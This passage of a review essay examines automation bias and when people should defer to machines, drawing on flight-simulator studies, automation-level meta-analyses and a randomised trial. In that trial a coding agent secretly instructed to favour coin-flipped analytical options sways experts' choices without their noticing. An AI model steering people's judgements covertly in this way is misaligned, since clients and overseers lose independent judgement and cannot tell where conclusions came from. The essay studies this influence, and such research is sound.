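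Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds in which they could, and the comparison group in 23%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI produce better-judged trust. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice rounds against the comparison group's 52%, so they had less to gain from advice. This may explain much of the gap in switching, but probably not why only the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was.

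People may also trust a machine about some groups and not others. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments with 605 to 1,345 participants. Participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, which is the opposite of automation bias, but they selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, a pattern called selective adherence.

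An average acceptance rate would hide a tendency to accept a system's warnings more often about some groups than others. Suppose officials receive equal numbers of fraud warnings about two ethnic groups, and accept 90% of those about one group and 50% of those about the other. They accept 70% overall, which looks like healthy scepticism. If the warnings are equally accurate for both groups, the officials have added their own bias and can point to the software to defend it.

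### The arithmetic of disagreement

When a machine answers yes-or-no questions more accurately than its operator, it is more likely to be right when they disagree. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time, the operator is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they disagree 340 times. The machine is right in 270 of these (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.3) and the operator in 70 (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.7), or about 21%. Always following the machine would give the operator 900 correct answers, compared with 700 if she always kept her own.

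Overruling the machine helps only if she picks the right occasions. If she overrules it in a random third of their disagreements, she corrects about 23 errors but introduces 90. She finishes with 833 right answers, which is much better than she would do alone but clearly worse than the machine.

To beat the machine, she needs a sign of its errors that is more than 3.9 times (270 ÷ 70) as common in the disagreements where she is right as in those where the machine is right. Suppose the task is reading scans, and the scan is blurred in 60% of the disagreements where she is right and 10% of those where the machine is right. If she overrules the machine only on blurred scans, she corrects 42 errors and introduces 27, for a total of 915 correct answers. If the scan were blurred in 20% of the disagreements where the machine is right, she would introduce 54 errors and do worse than by always following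 it.

An operator can use her own confidence to decide when to overrule the machine, if that confidence is accurate. Someone who is right 70% of the time overall may be right 95% of the time on a kind of case she knows well. If the machine is 90% accurate on those cases as well as overall, she should follow her own judgment on them.

In some fields the gap may already be wider than in this example. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and physicians with reference materials in 36%. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%. If their errors were unrelated,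 the system would be the correct one in about nine in ten of the hard cases where only one was right. But a simulated patient can't be examined or turn out to have left something out, and doctors in a clinic may pick up information that the software never receives.

### What happens when people keep the final say

In experiments, people who make the final decision usually end up with an accuracy between their own and the machine's, much like an operator who overrules at random. Hemmer and colleagues report that people generally do better with help from a good AI model, but that in the vast majority of cases the pair still does worse than the model alone. One of their sources is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that this meta-analysis found pairs more likely to beat both partners when the person is better than the machine, or when the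 machine does only part of the task. The experiments involved older systems. As machines improve, fewer people will be better than the machine, so on this evidence more pairs should do worse than the machine alone.

Hemmer and colleagues' first experiment shows how a human-AI pair can do better. For each of 15 houses, participants estimated the price, saw an AI model's estimate and then gave a final one. The model's inputs were the house's location, size and number of rooms. Half of the participants had the same facts, and the others also had a photograph that the model lacked.

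| Who estimated | Average error without photo | Average error with photo |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI model alone | $163,080 | n/a |
| Person after seeing the model's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The pair's lead over the model was small without the photograph and could easily have been chance, but it was larger and statistically significant when the photograph was included. Participants working alone were still far worse than the model, but the photograph gave them information the model lacked, which they could use to correct its errors.

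In their second experiment, people had to name the object in each of 15 distorted images. Alone, people were wrong about 30% of the time. They worked with one of two AI models. Both models were wrong on 27% of the images, but one, the complementary model, tended to be right on the images that people found hard. The pair's error rate was 25% with the ordinary model and 15% with the complementary one. So a machine can be much more useful than an equally accurate one if its mistakes differ more from its operator's.

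The quiz players also learned some of their machines' weaknesses. In one part of Gor and colleagues' tournament, teams raced to answer first and could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering. They muted more on topics where the AI systems did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have with the machines left on. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much and lost points that the machines would have won.

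### What average accuracy leaves out

The argument for following the machine rests on average accuracy, which can hide rare failures. Suppose one case in 100 is unfamiliar, and in those cases the machine is right only 20% of the time and the operator 70%. The machine can still be right 90% of the time overall if it scores just under 91% on the other cases. But when the two disagree on an unfamiliar case, the operator is right 90% of the time. An operator who always defers will usually be wrong in the cases that justify having an operator, although she can only do better if she recognises them.

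*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 low-confidence items, the ones on which human judgement was most needed. The AI was right on only 46 of them. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on those 46 items and by 5 points on the other 76, though the smaller gain may be due to chance. When people saw the AI's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. They could not have learned from a general accuracy score that the AI was wrong on most of these items.

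The 21% figure was also based on the assumption that the operator's errors and the machine's were unrelated. In the table, their accuracy stays at 70% and 90%, but how often they are wrong about the same case varies.

| In 1,000 yes-or-no cases | No shared errors | Unrelated errors | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 630 | 680 |
| Only the machine right | 300 | 270 | 220 |
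| Only the operator right | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Operator's share of right answers when they disagree | 25% | 21% | 8% |
| Share of wrong answers when they agree | 0% | 4.5% | 10.5% |

Even if the operator and the machine never make the same mistake, the operator is right in only a quarter of their disagreements. Shared errors strengthen the case for following the machine when the two disagree, but they also make agreement weaker evidence that both are right. In the quiz tournament, when one of the AI systems repeated a team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt a correct one more often, 64.5% of the time. A person who has learned a subject from the same sources as the machine, or from the machine itself, may share many of its errors.

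An accuracy figure also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the machine calls a scan clear but the doctor suspects cancer. Assume for simplicity that half of the patients scanned have cancer, and that the machine's 90% accuracy and the doctor's 70% hold for sick and healthy patients alike. The doctor then has only a 21% chance of being right. But if missing a cancer is more than 3.9 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, she should order the test even if she believes she is probably wrong. How much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary test is a value judgement that doesn't depend on the machine's accuracy.

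### When deference is a fault

If following a machine can be rational, doing so counts as a bias only when some further condition is met. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the machine without checking accessible evidence that contradicts it. The paper regards this as a form of negligence, which can be a moral failure when the stakes are high. In strong automation bias, the operator has looked at the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway.

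They write that deference may be rational when a system is reliably and significantly better than people at a task that people cannot check, or could check only by spending an unreasonable amount of time. They also excuse operators who had no realistic chance to check, for example because of their workload.

One objection to their distinction is that strong automation bias may hardly exist. An operator who looks at the evidence, doubts her own reading of it and follows a machine with a good record seems to act sensibly. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's actual abilities warrant, regardless of how confident the operator feels. They give the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the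 system's data contain too few gig workers like the applicant, yet he defers to it because it has usually been accurate.

The loan officer does seem to be at fault, because he has a specific reason to think the machine is weak on this kind of case and relies on its average record anyway. But Jovchevski and colleagues also judge deference by its results, which is less convincing. They cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help. The experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's in 67 cases, which improved the estimate in 29 and made it worse in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias.

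By that standard, the operator who always follows a 90% accurate machine shows strong automation bias in 70 cases out of 1,000, even though following it raises her accuracy from 70% to 90%. Anyone who follows an imperfect adviser will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. A better test is whether the operator had good reason to expect the machine to do better, given what she knew at the time. The pathologists' overall record is still a bad sign, because they lost slightly more than they gained by deferring.

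A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues is better evidence that strong automation bias exists. Players studied a partner's past choices and predicted whether the partner would cooperate. Among players who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Later trials would need to test whether people also defer to machines on questions without a correct answer.

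Jovchevski and colleagues think strong automation bias is wrong for reasons beyond accuracy. One is that it interferes with the operator's autonomy. Someone who believes an applicant is creditworthy, but acts on a machine's verdict that he is not, may be acting on beliefs she could easily see are inconsistent. They acknowledge that this argument does not cover every case. A patient who accepts a specialist's opinion over her own has changed her mind, which is not inconsistent. They place more weight on the claim that habitual overtrust weakens people's sense that they are entitled to decide at all.

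The other reason is that operators in high-stakes work have a duty to exercise human judgement. This is most persuasive where someone has to answer for the decision. A defendant or a patient may reasonably want reasons from a person who has considered the case, and "the system is usually right" is not such a reason. But if the machine is much better than the operator, exercising that judgement leads to additional mistakes that harm other people.

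Some operators defer to machines for reasons other than trust. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour reliably. They preferred to use them anyway because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Physicians who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that informs prescribing, may be flagged as "overprescribers" and could lose their licences. Teaching these people when the machine is likely to be wrong would change little unless their institutions also made it safer to overrule the machine.

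## The view that the division of work decides the outcome

Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, think that how far a machine dominates its operator depends less on the machine's accuracy or the operator's trust in it than on which parts of the job each does. One radiologist might use software to sharpen images, while another uses the same software to produce reports that she only approves. Even if they have the same training and attitude to machines, the second is worse placed to notice a mistake. If these researchers are right, designers can prevent much of the harm that Bainbridge feared and still get the benefit of an accurate machine.

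### From Fitts's list to stages and levels

Discussions of how to divide work between people and machines usually start from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report that ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts, wrote for American air traffic planners. Its list of eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011), compares people with the machines of the time. Six statements cover what people did better, such as perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. The other five cover what machines did better, such as repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should give each task to whichever does it better.

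Fitts's group were more careful than many of their readers. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and that the need to maintain people's skills might also matter. In the foreword, the psychologist Morris Viteles expected some readers to dispute the claims that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines" and that machines should do most of the monitoring. He thought experiments could settle the question. Bainbridge found 32 years later that designers often gave people the monitoring anyway.

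Critics object that a machine creates new work when it takes over a task. If a computer does a calculation, for example, someone still has to check what goes into it and notice when the result is absurd. Dekker and Woods called the assumption that a machine simply replaces a person the "substitution myth", and urged designers to stop asking who does what and to make machines better team players. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that engineers automate the tasks machines do better. They may be right, but the theory does not predict what happens to the person left with the remaining tasks.

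In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of how much of a task the machine does, known as levels of automation. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces a ten-level version. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

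In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) rated automation separately for four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. They did this because a single number can't describe a machine that gathers information by itself but leaves the decision to a person. They shared some of the critics' concern, because they started from the premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

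The table applies their scheme to an invented example in which a hospital checks chest scans for lung cancer. The software is equally accurate in all three designs.

| Stage | Low automation | Medium automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software sharpens the image | Software sharpens the image | Software sharpens the image |
| Analysing it | Radiologist looks for growths and judges the risk | Software marks growths and estimates the risk | Software marks growths and estimates the risk |
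| Deciding | Radiologist chooses the next step | Radiologist chooses the next step | Software chooses, and the radiologist has an hour to veto |
| Acting | Radiologist orders tests or closes the case | Radiologist orders tests or closes the case | Software orders tests or closes the case |

Suppose the medium- and high-automation designs both miss a small growth. With medium automation, the radiologist still has to choose the next step, so she has a reason to look at the image, although the software's marks may draw her eye away from the growth. With high automation, the software closes the case unless she opens it within the hour. With low automation, she searches the whole image herself, so the software can't mislead her about the growth, but she also gets no help finding growths she would miss.

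### Assigning work by uncertainty

The four stages describe how designers have divided a job, but not how they should. Cummings, an engineering professor, proposes dividing it by the kind of thinking each task requires. She takes three kinds from the engineer Jens Rasmussen and adds expertise as a fourth.

| What the task needs | Example from flying | What Cummings recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: a practised response to a visible error | Holding altitude and heading | Automate it if the sensors are reliable |
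| Rules: choosing and following a procedure | Responding to an engine warning light | Consider automating it if the rules are well tested |
| Knowledge: making a plan from an understanding of the situation | Choosing to land on the Hudson River after losing both engines | Let the machine organise and filter information |
| Expertise: using that knowledge in very different conditions | Handling many kinds of failure over a career | Let the person lead, with the machine as a teammate |

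Machines suit skill-based tasks because they can measure an error and correct it without tiring. Self-driving mining trucks follow their routes so exactly that their programmers have to add some randomness to keep the trucks from wearing ruts in the road. Rule-based tasks are harder for machines because the machine also has to recognise which rule applies.

The more uncertain a task is, the more of it should go to people, because a conventional program can weigh only the variables its designers thought to include. A route planner may send a driver towards an accident it has no information about, while a person may know about the accident or guess that something is wrong. Cummings also thinks people and machines can do better together. In one experiment she cites, an operator supervised several robots in a search task, and the results were up to 50% better when the operator could guide the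 automation than when it worked alone.

Parts of this scheme are out of date. In 2014 Cummings considered knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers "for now", but Microsoft's diagnostic system has since outperformed physicians on hard simulated cases, which surely require knowledge. Her point about uncertainty has held up better, because it concerns whether a case resembles those the machine was built for. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), a workshop record, describes her example of a stop sign that a computer-vision system classified as a speed limit sign after someone stuck a few pieces of tape on it.

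But a case that is hard for the machine may be hard for the person too. At the same workshop, Cummings described a small experiment in which people flew a drone either by hand or through a computer. The computer helped in normal conditions. In a simulated accident it could slow people down, but they did no worse with it than when flying by hand.

Her account of expertise also raises a problem for her scheme. She argues that a pilot who has handled many failures is more expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without any, and that people master skills and rules before they acquire deeper knowledge. If machines take over the skills and rules, beginners may never become the experts that the scheme relies on for the hardest cases.

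### The trade-off between routine work and failures

Researchers have tested different divisions of work by giving people more or less automation for the same task and then making it fail. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, though not all of them included a failure. They counted automation as greater if it worked at a higher level or covered later stages, such as deciding. Within each experiment they ranked the designs from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. The correlation is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher result, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

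| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help while it worked and to leave people less able to cope when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations measure how consistent the pattern was rather than how large the losses were, because a small but statistically significant difference counted as much as a large one. Only five of the nine experiments that included a failure found that more automation made performance worse.

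The trade-off was much sharper in the six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped select the decision. In the scan example, this is the step from medium to high automation. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues argue that people stay aware of the situation when they choose an action themselves, and lose that awareness when the machine chooses for them.

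This boundary is the most useful finding for designers, but the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after a failure, so the −0.90 comes from those two. Members of the meta-analysis team ran both.

Onnasch and colleagues found no threshold below which automation improved routine performance without worsening performance during failures. Designers therefore have to weigh routine gains against losses during failures. Suppose a highly automated system leads to errors in 2% of cases when it works and 60% when it fails, compared with 5% and 30% for a less automated one. The highly automated system produces fewer errors overall as long as it fails in less than about one case in 11. If an error during a failure does ten times as much harm as a routine one, the threshold drops to about one case in 100. High automation could therefore be the better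 choice for a very reliable machine, even if its operators coped badly with its rare failures.

### Whether the trade-off holds for professionals

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) doubt that these results apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. In those four, more automation improved routine performance once, worsened it once and made no difference twice. Only one of the four, which studied air traffic controllers, tested a failure, and more automation had no effect there.

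They also report that practitioners have found little use for levels of automation. Several airlines based policies on fixed levels and later dropped those policies, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not fit on one scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

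The same researchers then looked for the trade-off among licensed nuclear power crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that the crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and that automation had no detectable effect on their workload or on how they handled failures.

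*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) is a reply by three of the meta-analysis's four authors. Its most persuasive point is that a valve in the simulated plant failed, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures never did. Such software may well help people manage faults. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and its awareness test covered which readings mattered, not their current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

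This reply means that the nuclear study does not refute the trade-off, but evidence that the trade-off affects professionals is still missing. Wickens and colleagues call that an open question. The nuclear results do suggest that automation can support skilled operators through an equipment fault without reducing their awareness, at least while the automation itself works.

### Shifting the work as conditions change

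*What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) attributes many of automation's harms to designers who fix its type and level in advance. Adaptive automation instead shifts work between the person and the machine as conditions change, for example when the person's workload rises. According to *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003), researchers proposed it to avoid the fatigue of long manual work and the loss of awareness that comes with fixed automation. An operator who regularly takes back part of the job might also keep more skill than one who only watches.

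But each handover takes attention. Suppose software starts assigning altitudes when an air traffic controller has more than 15 aircraft, and hands the job back when the number falls. The controller has to notice the change and stop giving her own instructions at the moment she is busiest. When the job comes back, she has to work out what the software assigned and what it was about to do. If each handover takes her 20 seconds, the software has to save her more than 40 seconds of work to be worthwhile, and a short burst of traffic may be over by then.

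Leaving the controller to decide when to switch also gives her one more decision to make under pressure, while leaving it to the software may surprise her. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) warns that more adaptable automation may be less predictable, and that overloaded automated systems have tended to break down suddenly, while people get worse gradually. A system that takes on more work at peak demand could therefore fail when the operator is least able to take that work back. The report also describes newer statistical systems as less brittle than those based on fixed rules, so this risk may have fallen.

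Software also needs a way to detect when the operator is overloaded. De Winter and Dodou describe a model that delays messages to a car driver according to the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road. They doubt that such calculations will work outside the laboratory, where many other things affect a driver.

### What this view has to show

Researchers who hold this view need to show that some division of work keeps most of the machine's benefit and leaves the operator able to cope without the machine. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues supports the claim that the division matters. But they also concluded that routine performance and low workload trade off directly against awareness and skill. If this trade-off holds everywhere, designers can choose which loss to accept but can't avoid both.

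Some evidence suggests a better compromise. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the release of the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled the release than under full automation, and both arrangements produced less tracking error than manual control. This fits the idea that choosing the action keeps people engaged, but a quick response on a monitoring task doesn't show that pilots could find the targets when the computer gets them wrong.

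The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already assumes that engagement matters. Its design standard, *Automation*, requires designers to give users "relevant and meaningful tasks" at every level of automation, on the grounds that people can't stay aware of a system by watching it passively. According to NASA training slides, people also cope better with failures if the machine makes clear what it is doing. Onnasch and colleagues found no such benefit from clearer displays, but they had too few studies to rule it out.

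A convincing test would compare professionals under several divisions of work, both with each other and with people who did the job by hand throughout. It would also have to include failures of the automation itself and run for months or years. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis gave students a task they could learn in a few hours, which is enough time to lose track of what a machine is doing but too little to lose a professional skill.

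## Do people follow the machine when it has no better grounds?

It can be sensible to follow a machine that is usually right, so an operator who adopts its wrong answer has not necessarily deferred too much. To find out whether people defer without good grounds, researchers have to remove them. They can make the machine fail while better evidence is in plain view, or randomly choose which of two equally defensible options it recommends.

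### Reliable gauges and an unreliable aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever one gauge entered its red zone, three gauges did so together, or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. Each student faced 100 of these events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

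Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It missed six events and gave a wrong recommendation for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid overlooked | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
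| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | n/a |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row counts omission errors. Both groups saw the same six events on the same gauges, so the difficulty of the events can't explain why students with the aid missed so many more. The second row counts commission errors. Only one student followed none of the wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed all six. (The report's discussion says that students with the aid were 65% accurate on the overlooked events, but 2.44 misses out of six means 59%.)

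These students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events and 94% of its recommendations were right, but on average they put both figures at about 82%. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. They answered that question after the trials, so some may have been explaining mistakes they had already noticed. The students using the aid also tracked the target no better than the other group, so any attention they saved on the gauges did not improve their tracking.

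The experiment does not show whether students who followed a wrong recommendation had looked at the gauges. Some may never have checked them, and others may have seen a normal reading and pressed the button anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues would call the second case strong automation bias.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it, because it helped them with the 88 events it handled correctly. They handled 88.67 events correctly, about what they would have scored by simply obeying it. The gauges were never wrong, so a student who used the aid as a prompt and then checked them could have come close to 100. According to the published abstract, students without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits.

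Skitka repeated the task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events the aid overlooked and followed 3.25 of its six wrong recommendations. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure, although both members were responsible for monitoring, so two people watching the same aid evidently do not check it independently.

### A preference set by coin flip

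The students had a right answer in front of them, but many professional decisions have no right answer, and experts are supposed to supply the judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of that assumption.

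In the study, 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what, each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They studied a fictional farming cooperative that paid for an advisory service. Each analyst estimated how much the service raised productivity and recommended either extending it to every farm or closing it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions this work involved and the options for each.

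| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare how they changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Close it |

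A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to give way if the data clearly supported the other. None of the participants guessed that it had these instructions.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have matched it half the time even if it had no influence. The researchers' main measure therefore compares how often participants chose an option when the coin flip made the agent favour it and when it made the agent favour the alternative. For example, 100 analysts might have an agent that favours yield per hectare, and another 100 an agent that favours yield per unit of cost. If 86% of each group go along with the agent, 86 analysts in the first group and 14 in the second choose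 yield per hectare, a difference of 72 percentage points.

The 72% figure is a better measure of the agent's influence than the 86%. Assuming nobody picked an option to spite the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever way the coin fell. Half of those choices happened to match the agent's preference, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

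### From the analysis to the recommendation

The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, which means they agreed with the agent about 58% of the time. If the agent had no influence, chance would produce an effect that strong about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. The trial also had much less data on this question, because each analyst made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical decisions.

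The analysts also had less left to decide by then. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% before it would extend the service, and each analyst already had an estimate to compare with that threshold. Suppose the service raised yield per hectare by 5%, but farms spent more to achieve it, so yield per unit of cost rose by only 2%. Without further persuasion, an analyst who had chosen yield per hectare would probably recommend extending the service, and one who had chosen yield per unit of cost would probably recommend closing it.

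An additional analysis fits this explanation. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's four analytical preferences alone, compared with 61% if they always guessed the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis, and the difference amounts to only about ten analysts, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the result suggests that an agent could largely determine a recommendation without discussing it. A manager who wanted to keep control of the conclusion would have to pay attention to the choice of measure, which may look like a technical detail.

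The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but with so few people it could easily be chance.

### Analysts who had already taken a side

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose the other option.

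When analysts had already taken a side and the agent opposed it, 60% switched. That was 53 points more than when the agent agreed with them, which implies that only about 7% switched in that case. Like the two-answer method described earlier, this comparison starts from a view the person has already expressed. It probably rests on a few dozen decisions at most, since analysts seldom spoke first. Even so, the effect is too large to be a fluke, and it rules out the possibility that the agent only influenced people who had no preference.

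Some analysts may have switched because they found the agent's honest arguments for a defensible choice convincing. Others may have gone along because the choice seemed unimportant or because arguing would have taken time. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right, and switching alone doesn't show that the analysts stopped thinking.

### What the analysts said afterwards

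After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others were.

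The 85% who didn't mention the agent weren't necessarily unaware of its influence. The researchers asked people to justify their choices, and people can give their reasons without saying where they got them. An analyst who learned an argument from a textbook might not mention the textbook either. An analyst persuaded by the agent would repeat its best argument because it was now her own reason too.

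This matters to the report's readers because a client who receives a signed, well-argued recommendation will usually assume that the analyst weighed the alternatives. In this trial the option had often been chosen by a coin flip, and nobody could have told that from the written reasons. A client who checked by asking the analyst to explain the choice would mostly have heard the agent's arguments again.

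### How far the trial can be trusted

The agent's instructions told it to favour an option, so it pushed harder than an ordinary agent would. The trial therefore measures how people respond when an agent takes a side, and an agent without such instructions could have a weaker effect. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 participants had started, so early results could have shaped the plan. Late registration is very unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect, but it is another reason to be cautious about the borderline result for the recommendation.

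The trial used one task with invented data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience as analysts. People who know farming well may have firmer views on whether yield per hectare matters more than yield per unit of cost. No analyst worked with a human colleague who had been assigned a side in the same way, so the trial cannot show that people defer more to an agent than to a person. KIberblick points out that the first person to propose a number in a meeting also tends to pull everyone else towards it.

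The trial did include some analysts who worked without AI. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The analysts without AI also took longer, a median of 90 minutes against 65. But this group was small, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. The gap in serious flaws is still large enough to suggest that the agent helped with the part of the work that has right and wrong answers.

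That helps to explain why the analysts deferred. Someone who has just watched an agent write sound code has some reason to take its views on method seriously, and if both options are defensible, accepting its suggestion doesn't make the analysis less accurate. Each analyst may have behaved reasonably. But deferring harms the client who wanted an independent judgement, and the harm grows when many analysts use the same agent.

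### One agent, many analysts

In the trial, the coin flips spread the agent's preferences evenly over the options. But when it was not told to take a side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. It would therefore tend to push all the analysts who work with it in the same direction.

Two analysts working alone who each made the four analytical decisions at random would agree on all four about 6% of the time (1 in 16). If both used an agent with the same preferences and each followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on any one decision 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four 33% of the time. A client who commissioned two separate reports could easily take that agreement as confirmation, although neither analyst has new evidence. Real analysts don't choose at random, and an ordinary agent may persuade fewer of them, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of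 the effect.

Herdagdelen and colleagues worry about this in science, policy and AI safety research. If researchers rely on a model's judgement when they design a test of that model, a second team using the same model may repeat their choices. Ordinary review won't help much either, because reviewers look for errors, and choosing either option would not be an error.

Uniform choices can also have a benefit. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared two coding agents with human research teams that had studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Earlier work on the human teams had found that the researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their estimates differed. When the experimenters gave the agents an anti-immigration belief, the average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The assigned belief changed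 some of the agents' choices, but not in the way the researchers' beliefs had changed theirs.

So an agent may keep an analyst's politics out of the result, which is an improvement. But when human teams disagree, readers can also see that a conclusion depends on debatable choices. They lose that signal if every team's agent makes the same choices, and hiring analysts with different beliefs would not necessarily restore it.

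### Bad advice where people would have had no answer

Capraro and colleagues (2026) tested how people answered questions with and without advice from a deliberately weak model, when they could also answer "I don't know". Without the advice, people said they didn't know 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With it, they said so 3% of the time and their accuracy fell to 9%.

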